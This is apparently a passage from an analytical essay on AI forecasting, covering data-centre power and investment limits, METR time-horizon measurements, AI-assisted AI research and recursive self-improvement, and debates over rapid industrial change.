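Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 machines built between 2019 and 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, while cost and power needs doubled every year. Computing per watt therefore improved by only about 26% a year, much more slowly than before Dennard scaling ended. Pilz and colleagues extended these trends to project that the leading system's power demand would grow from 300 megawatts in March 2025 to 9 gigawatts in 2030, when it would have two million chips and cost \$200 billion.

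The same doubling applied to New Carlisle gives, for November 2030,

$$1.037 \times 2^4 \approx 16.6\ \text{gigawatts}$$

American power stations produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, so this site would need about 3.5% of national generation. (Pilz and colleagues' figure is lower mainly because their trend reaches 9 gigawatts early in 2030.) The country could spare that much, but delivering it to one place would be much harder, because even the largest American power station, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of only 6.8 gigawatts. If the doubling continued, one site would need all of the country's 2023 output in about September 2035, so the trend has to slow before then.

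The table compares this with two slower cases over the same four years. The last column shows how much the site's total computing power would grow.

| Power growth per year | Gain in computing per watt per year | Power in November 2030 | Share of US generation in 2023 | Growth in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 16.6 gigawatts | 3.5% | 43 times |
| 50% | 28% | 5.2 gigawatts | 1.1% | 14 times |
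| 50% | 50% | 5.2 gigawatts | 1.1% | 26 times |

The 28% is Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly improvement in chips since 2010. The 50% would require something more, such as less precise arithmetic. Compared with the first case, the site would reach 43 times its present computing power about 21 months later in the second case and about 8 months later in the third. Halving the growth of power would therefore cause a much shorter delay than the difference between 16.6 and 5.2 gigawatts suggests.

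Even the first case falls well short of fourfold annual growth, which would multiply training compute by 256 in four years. The rest would have to come from longer training runs, less precise arithmetic, or joining several sites.

Current construction plans are closer to the slower cases. An increase from 1,037 to 2,263 megawatts in about a year and a half is growth of roughly 67% a year. This could be an underestimate, because Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has started.

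### Waiting for electricity

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or about 3% of all electricity. The agency raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 in its November report. AI-focused data centres account for much of the growth, and Enlit World reports that the IEA projects they will use 465 terawatt-hours, three times the 2025 level.

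The IEA's projection of electricity use by AI data centres in 2030 doesn't fit the trend in chips. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year and computing per watt improved by 28% a year, electricity use would nearly double every year. AI data centres would then use more than 4,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about nine times the IEA's figure. So either chip sales must slow sharply, or efficiency must improve much faster than before, or the IEA's projection is far too low.

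The IEA expects a slowdown. In its presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), it says its outlook for 2030 has hardly changed since 2025, despite much higher investment, because of supply chain shortages. According to the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in*, buyers wait two to three years for transformers, five for gas turbines and one to two for high-end memory. New transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years.

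The cost of power is a smaller problem than the delay in getting it. In 2024 an H100 cost about \$30,000. Epoch AI estimated that building gas power capacity to run it would add \$1,500 to \$4,000, and operating that capacity another \$2,000. Power therefore cost at most a fifth as much as the chip, though Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40% by 2030. Companies can afford to pay far more than the usual price for electricity, but paying more doesn't get a transmission line built within a year.

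Comparisons of growth rates can make the shortage look worse than it is. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) contrasts growth of 19% a year in data centres' power demand with 2% for the grid. But American data centres used about 20 of the 477 gigawatts at the time of the 2024 study. At those rates, they would have added about 4 gigawatts in the first year, while the grid added nearly 10. Data centres would not have added more each year than the grid until about 2030.

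Data centres strain local grids because they cluster in a few places. Planned projects in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed the peak demand that the local grids can support, and the IEA expects that companies will not build all of them. Many projects are speculative, so the queue exaggerates real demand. Local governments have also begun to refuse new projects, and *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reported in August that numerous jurisdictions had already imposed moratoriums on construction.

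### How long the money lasts

The four largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent \$224 billion on capital equipment in 2024 and \$413 billion in 2025, and projections for 2026 range from \$600 billion to \$700 billion (Quartz, 2026). If spending grew by 60% a year from the middle of that range, it would pass \$4 trillion in 2030 alone, more than a tenth of the American economy. The IEA expects about \$4 trillion of further investment in total by 2030, across all companies and including energy equipment. That averages around \$1 trillion a year, so the IEA's outlook implies that spending will grow much more slowly than it has so far.

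Individual AI companies will run into this problem sooner. Anthropic spent \$433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending quadruples each year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to \$640 billion a year, about as much as the four cloud companies together planned to spend in 2026.

Cloud companies have so far paid for most of their data centres out of profits from other businesses. If their spending outgrows those profits, they will have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building, and investors can change their minds much faster than power stations can be built. Energy News Beat's *The AI Boom Didn't Run Out of Demand* reports that the Nasdaq share index closed one day in November 11.2% below its level of 6 October, even though Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of \$115.8 billion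 and Amazon and Meta had not cut their spending plans.

This spending has no fixed ceiling, because revenue from AI could fund further growth. The world's workers earn about \$60 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argued in 2024 that investing trillions would make sense if AI could replace even part of their labour. The argument is reasonable, but investors would have to provide much of the money before they knew whether AI could replace that labour.

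### What loosens each limit

Better algorithms could ease all of these limits at once. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. Four more years at that rate would equal a 64-fold increase in computing power, more than any row of the table above. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that most of the gain came from improvements that help more as models get larger, especially the switch to the transformer, the design current language models use. If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow the gains from algorithms.

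Greater efficiency also hasn't reduced data centres' total electricity use. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the energy used per AI task is falling faster than it has for any other technology in history. Data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025, because more people used AI and gave it more demanding work.

Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. SpaceXAI did this at its first Colossus site, which it built in 122 days and ran partly on gas turbines brought in on trailers. Companies have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation, but only 5.6 are under construction. The IEA doubts that on-site generation will help much, because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators, and its power is more expensive and less reliable. Companies also have to wait for turbines, as other buyers do.

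Training one model across several sites gets round the limits of any single place. The sites can each process part of a batch, then share the results before starting the next. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting data centres across the United States. Light in the fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to go round it, and each update needs two trips, so 300 days would allow

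$$\frac{300 \times 86{,}400}{0.11} \approx 240\ \text{million updates}$$

This is enough for a run of about $6 \times 10^{31}$ operations, far above the power limit. The sites would also need much faster connections than one network switch can provide, but fibre is cheap compared with the chips. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, so training across sites works at least on a small scale. It helps with local power shortages but not with a national one, because each site still needs its own power.

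Companies can make up for a shortage of text with synthetic data, which AI models generate. It works best where a computer can check the answers. For example, a model can write a hundred programs, and the company can keep those that pass a test. Since late 2024 companies have used this kind of training heavily, and models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming. There is much less evidence that synthetic data helps in subjects where computers can't check the answers, and training repeatedly on a model's own unfiltered output can make later models worse. Epoch AI roughly estimates that generating enough good data would take about as much compute as training on it. Easing the data shortage this way would then about double the compute needed, which would require more power and chips.

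A company's compute can also grow faster than the world's supply if the company takes a larger share. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Taking all of it would increase their combined compute at most fivefold, and they could do this only once. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI companies split their power about equally among training, experiments and running models for customers. Customers' demand has since been growing faster than supply, so companies give up more sales when they use compute for large training runs.

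### Whether growth slows before 2030

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger clusters take longer to build. Buying chips for an existing site typically takes one to two years, while building a site of more than a gigawatt usually takes several. This matters if companies want to see what one cluster achieves before they pay for the next. In a simple version of the argument, each cluster is $k$ times as large as the last and takes $L$ years, so compute grows each year by a factor of

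$$g = k^{1/L}$$

Growth is 4.6 times a year if each tenfold step takes 18 months and only 2.2 times a year if each takes three years. But companies needn't finish one generation of sites before starting the next, and they are now building several at once. Epoch AI also gave one of its examples, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, a completion date of late 2029 or 2030, but the November 2026 ranking puts completion in 2028, which weakens the argument.

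The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. Another increase in compute as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, argues the opposite, that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It accepts that a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation or a shortage of chips or energy could break the trend, and that automated research could speed it up. In separate work with an electricity research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Doubling New Carlisle's power every year would bring it close to the top of that range by 2030, and 50% annual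 growth would bring it above the bottom.

The evidence so far points to a moderate slowdown. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its list puts Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and shows no larger site until October 2027. The largest site in January 2028 has 3.7 million, so computing power would double about every ten months between July 2026 and January 2028.

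Such a slowdown would delay very large training runs but not prevent them. Grok 4 used $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in July 2025, and a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ would need 400 times as many. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches that level in late 2029. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it gets there in early 2032, and if it only doubles each year, in early 2034. Forecasts that depend on reaching a certain amount of compute should therefore allow for an error of at least four years from this cause alone.

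### Limits missing from the list

These forecasters have calculated how much of each input the trend requires and compared it with the likely supply, which Asimov did not do for his hovering cars. Some engineers made such calculations in the 1950s, including those who weighed the shielding for nuclear bombers. But today's calculations appear in the public forecasts, so anyone can check them against later events.

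A forecast can measure the known limits and still miss others. The 2024 study correctly identified power as the likely first limit, but it treated gas plants as a quick source of more power because they could be built in under two years. By 2026 the wait for a turbine alone was five years. The study's discussion of politics was mainly about regulation and carbon targets, but much of the resistance since then has come from residents who blame data centres for higher electricity bills. The IEA has not yet found a clear link between data centres and electricity prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, but voters can block a site even if they are wrong about the cause.

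The limits set by power, chips, data and money concern how much computing companies can do, not how much a model learns from it. Robots had fast enough computers years before they could clear a table, because they still lacked data about movement and a good sense of touch.

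## What the record implies for claims about advanced AI

People who doubt forecasts of advanced AI often use the mid-century record in a short argument:

1. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s extended trends and missed the constraints that ended them.
2. People who forecast advanced AI are also extending trends.
3. Their forecasts therefore deserve little trust.

Extending trends explains only some of the old forecasters' failures. Some of the worst predictions had no measured trend behind them. When Thring promised a household robot within ten years, nobody had figures showing that such robots were steadily improving. Forecasters who did extend a measured quantity had mixed results. Moore's component counts and Asimov's doubling rule for population held up for decades, while the trends in travel speed and energy use per person did not. The record is therefore evidence against extending a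 trend without checking what it depends on, but not against extending trends in general.

AI forecasters extend trends, but some also check whether there will be enough inputs to sustain them, as Epoch AI did for power, chips and data. The argument from failed mid-century predictions is much stronger against forecasters who don't check.

The conclusion also depends on the reference class, meaning the set of past cases against which somebody compares a new forecast. In Albright's scoring, Kahn and Wiener did much better on computers and communication than in any other field. AI resembles computing in that a company can copy a program at almost no cost and test a new version the same day. But a forecast that AI will fill the world with robot factories is also a forecast about heavy machinery. Anyone who puts "advanced AI" as a whole into one class has mostly decided the answer already. It makes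 more sense to judge three claims separately:

- AI systems will keep getting better at tasks that people can measure.
- They will take over AI research.
- They will quickly transform the physical economy.

### Karnofsky's reply and Luu's answer

Karnofsky accepts the comparison with past futurists and argues that it isn't damaging. Asimov got about half of his difficult predictions right. Karnofsky thinks that if forecasts of transformative AI are that good, people should take seriously the idea that AI will make this the most important century in history. He thinks this may be true even if the forecasts are only as good as Heinlein's.

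This is a reasonable argument about what deserves attention, because a 10% chance of something enormous is worth preparing for. But it doesn't show that AI forecasts have a 50% chance of being right, because a hit rate describes a whole set of predictions, and Asimov's set contained few claims as large as those about AI. One reader objected to Karnofsky that an explosion in productivity and digital copies of people are far more dramatic than anything in the lists he had scored.

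Karnofsky also thinks current work is more careful. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein mostly guessed, while recent forecasters have surveyed hundreds of AI researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and practised assigning accurate probabilities to their beliefs. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that this might make the forecasts slightly worse, because people who write official-looking reports try to look respectable as well as be right. Arb's data collector answered that the science-fiction writers had a strong incentive to be entertaining. Neither of them had data on which bias is larger.

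Luu objects that the newer forecasts add probabilities to the same methods that failed before. His main example is Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. It uses comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, then estimates when somebody could afford it. Karnofsky summarised the result as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

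The model's probability depends heavily on how much computing a dollar will buy. Luu points out that the model gives 34% if computers never improve again and 88% if computing becomes free and unlimited. The report expects a millionfold improvement and treats ten-thousandfold as conservative. Luu says that its author was not a chip specialist and more or less made these numbers up, and he argues that the resulting probability is no more reliable than the guesses behind it.

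He is right about the guess, but a weak estimate can be wrong in either direction. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, largely because AI had improved faster than she expected.

Luu also gives an example of a correct trend leading to a wrong prediction. The business author Patrick Dixon foresaw roughly how cheap telephone lines would become, and concluded that homes would have many of them. The same could happen with AI, where the best-known trend measures performance on a particular set of tasks.

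### Continued gains on measured tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the model succeeds half the time. If $\beta = 1$, a model with a horizon of ten hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of two and a half hours. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that somebody can leave the model to work reliably for ten hours.

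| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from a January 2026 revision called Time Horizon 1.1. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. In that revision, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning (training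 by trial and error).

These differences can shift a prediction by more than a year. A working month is about 167 hours, nearly five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. AI would reach that level in early 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, or in mid-2028 with one of 196 days.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR (2026) changed its tasks for the January revision, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes progress in 2023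 and 2024 look a little less impressive, and progress since then rather more impressive.

By spring 2026 the best models were also too capable for METR's existing tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

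Several forecasts of AI progress on measured tasks have been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) to predict results on four AI benchmarks. When it checked in 2025, the experts had on average given the actual results a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, ten years too late. A more recent forecast, based on data up to April 2026, gave models that answer without writing out their reasoning a median time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's newest model probably already has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

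*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, erred in the other direction. In the scenario, AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The group expected the best coding agents to score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the actual figure that August was about 75%. In early 2026, they estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take about three.

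Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark results exaggerate what AI can do at work. In internal data from OpenAI and Google, models complete much shorter real tasks than METR's trend suggests. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend or *AI 2027* implied. People may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. But benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a definite right answer, and most jobs include many messier tasks without one.

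METR's series covers about seven years, which is another reason for caution. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a five-year forecast from seven years of data has a typical error about 45% larger than one from 33 years, if both series are equally noisy. There is good evidence that AI will keep improving at tasks with checkable answers for the next year or two, but predictions of the year in which it will pass a given level are much less reliable.

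### Automating AI research

If AI becomes excellent at programming, the speedup in AI research will depend on how much of that research is programming. Amdahl's law, which describes the limited benefit of extra processors, applies here too. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole project runs $1/(1 - p + p/s)$ times as fast.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code, 30 waiting for experiments to run and 30 deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 64 days, about 1.6 times as fast as before. Even instant coding would only raise this to 1.7. If AI also makes the decisions ten times as fast, the project takes 37 days, or 2.7 times the original speed. Waiting for experiments then takes up 30 of the 37 days, and the company needs more chips to shorten it.

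The formula assumes that people keep working the same way. But a team that can produce code with almost no effort might run several projects at once, or write better software that makes each experiment easier to run. The calculation can therefore help predict where the next delay will appear, but it may underestimate the eventual gain.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured something similar in ordinary software development. The study followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and finished releases by only 30%.

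Demirer and colleagues think that human work, such as reviewing the code, holds back the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

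where $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Raising $X$ to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises $Y$ by 24%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The same study found more new apps in most of the four app stores it examined, but no increase in total use. The new apps may be poor, or customers may take time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use. AI laboratories mostly write this kind of software, and they don't have to find customers for a better training program. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer also says that companies still use procedures designed before AI, so some of the delay may disappear when they reorganise.

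The laboratories' own figures are much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that supplied code snippets to agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, and code output per person has risen eightfold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. These numbers show how heavily the companies use AI, but code output can grow faster than progress.

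An outside investigation gives a better idea of the effect on progress. METR spent August to October 2026 at Anthropic, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On those numbers, the use of AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would fit Amdahl's formula if AI had made about half of the research eight times as fast, though lines of code are a crude measure of speed.

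METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident about this. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take a good deal on trust.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this puts Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI made a fictional company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. So the scenario looks too slow when judged by the acceleration of research, but too fast when judged by its 2025 benchmark scores or Naam's data from real work.

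AI is still weak at the parts of research that depend on judgement. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results make sense if companies train models mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check.

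Returns to AI R&D may also diminish. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones first. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours of work, and that six AI models with budgets of up to \$10,000 made only small contributions. This was a hard test because the agents started from a highly optimised program.

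### Whether the loop sustains itself

A twofold acceleration matters much more if it leads to another one. Better AI could produce better algorithms, which would produce better AI, and so on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. Their condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1$$

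Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, or how fast the computing needed for a given ability falls, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. Their ratio measures how much progress a given increase in effort produces. The second term, $\varepsilon_R$, is the proportional rise in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The last term, $\varepsilon_C$, is the number of points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.

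Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. They estimate $\varepsilon_C$ at 6.5. The condition then holds if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since February 2025. That gives

$$\varepsilon_R = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

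or 9% a point, well below the threshold.

This result is sensitive to two poorly measured numbers. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from staff rating their own productivity. But the paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table gives the left-hand side of the condition for each combination.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Staff twice as productive | Staff four times as productive |
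|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times a year | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable of the four combinations reaches 1. Even the lower productivity estimates may be too high here, because staff time is only one input to research. But the effect of each extra point has probably been growing, and these figures are averages over more than a year.

Two METR staff members co-wrote the paper. In a note about it, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR considers whether shortages of data, training compute or compute for experiments would limit progress, and doesn't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming.

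AI is therefore already speeding up AI research by a useful amount, at least at one company. It is much less certain that AI will take over the research completely, or that each speedup will lead to further ones. Progress in mid-century technologies often stopped when a new limit replaced the old one, and in AI research the obvious candidates for the next limit are experiments and judgement. But researchers have identified these possible limits in advance and are trying to measure them, which rarely happened with household robots.

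### Rapid change in the physical economy

Some forecasters expect advanced AI to transform industry within a few years. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought describe AI first directing human workers, then running robot factories that build more robots and factories. They think the number of these factories could double every year or faster. *AI 2027* suggests that superintelligent AI could be producing a million robots a month about a year after it starts trying to, partly by taking over car factories.

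Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Making a million a month would mean raising that rate more than 900 times, or nearly ten doublings. The United States raised its production of military aircraft from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, which is one doubling a year. At that pace, today's robot makers would reach a million a month in about 2035. Converting car factories would be quicker, as it was for aircraft, but Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run still took about three years to reach full production. During the war, the American government also bought every aircraft and could overrule most objections.

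In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for much slower change. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products that use them, and people and organisations changing how they work. When factories adopted electricity, owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors and trained people to use them.

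Narayanan and Kapoor add that high-risk uses spread slowly because failures have serious consequences, and that regulators slow the spread further. They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

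Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. More importantly, he argued, AI that improves AI doesn't have to spread through the economy first, because the company that builds it also uses it. If this produced systems far more capable than people, those systems might redesign factories much faster than the managers of the 1890s did.

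Later in 2025, people from both sides published a joint statement agreeing that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal. They mainly disagree about how soon somebody will build such a system. Kapoor told reporters in November 2026 that the models' failures on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

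Alexander's reply is stronger for AI research than for industry. An intelligent system could design a mine or a drug quickly, but it would still need ore, machinery, permits and patients. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think AI is more likely to speed up a narrow set of easily checked tasks in the near term than to cause a broad acceleration. AI could shorten delays that exist only because people are slow at planning and paperwork, but the remaining delays resemble the obstacles that stopped nuclear bombers and flying cars. Rapid physical change also requires most of the progress that the other two claims predict, so it must be less likely than either.

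### A test for forecasts

The mid-century failures suggest four steps for checking a forecast:

1. Name everything the predicted technology needs.
2. Calculate how much of each will be available at the predicted date.
3. Find the one that fails first.
4. Ask who would have to want the result, and who would have to permit it.

Heinlein predicted in 1950 that by 2000 people would travel at a thousand miles an hour for a cent a mile. This is easy to test, since such travel needs an aircraft, a crew, fuel and passengers. Concorde later flew a little faster and used about 21 kilograms of fuel per mile for 100 seats, or 0.07 gallons per seat per mile. At the 1950 price of roughly 10 cents a gallon, each passenger's fuel would have cost 0.7 cents a mile. The remaining 0.3 cents is far too little to cover the aircraft, the crew and everything else.

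The prediction is wrong even after adjusting for inflation. A cent in 1950 was worth about 7 cents in 2000. That year, Concorde's fuel cost more than 6 cents a seat-mile, and its passengers paid over a dollar a mile. Even ordinary American airlines charged about 14 cents a mile. Heinlein could not have known Concorde's exact fuel use, but engineers of the time could have told him that drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. The prediction therefore fails first on cost. The fourth step would have raised another problem, because people on the ground had to put up with the sonic booms.

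In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. Doing so requires computing power, the ability to carry out long technical tasks, and good judgement about which research to do.

Computing power probably won't be the first requirement to fall short. Epoch AI's estimates of growth in the world's supply range from about 2.5 to 3.3 times a year, which would make the supply roughly 7 to 12 times as large by the end of 2028. Even at the lower rate, a laboratory could run seven times as many experiments of today's size, though fewer if experiments have to grow along with the models. AI's ability to complete long technical tasks won't obviously fall short either. A time horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would reach about two working years by the end of 2028 if it doubled every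 four months, or about three working months if it doubled every 196 days.

Judgement is the most likely to fail, because there is no established trend to extend and in November 2026 the models could not design a single evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use. As for permission, the leading companies plainly want such a system, although Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace. Governments could restrict training, and local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But Clark predicted only that a system could build its successor, so his prediction could come true even if nobody allowed the system to do so.

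Heinlein's prediction fails on a calculation that anyone can do today, but Clark's depends on an ability that researchers have only begun to measure. If models start designing evaluations that METR's staff want to use, Clark's date will look much more plausible. If they learn to finish year-long programming tasks but still can't design such evaluations, judgement will look like the limiting factor.
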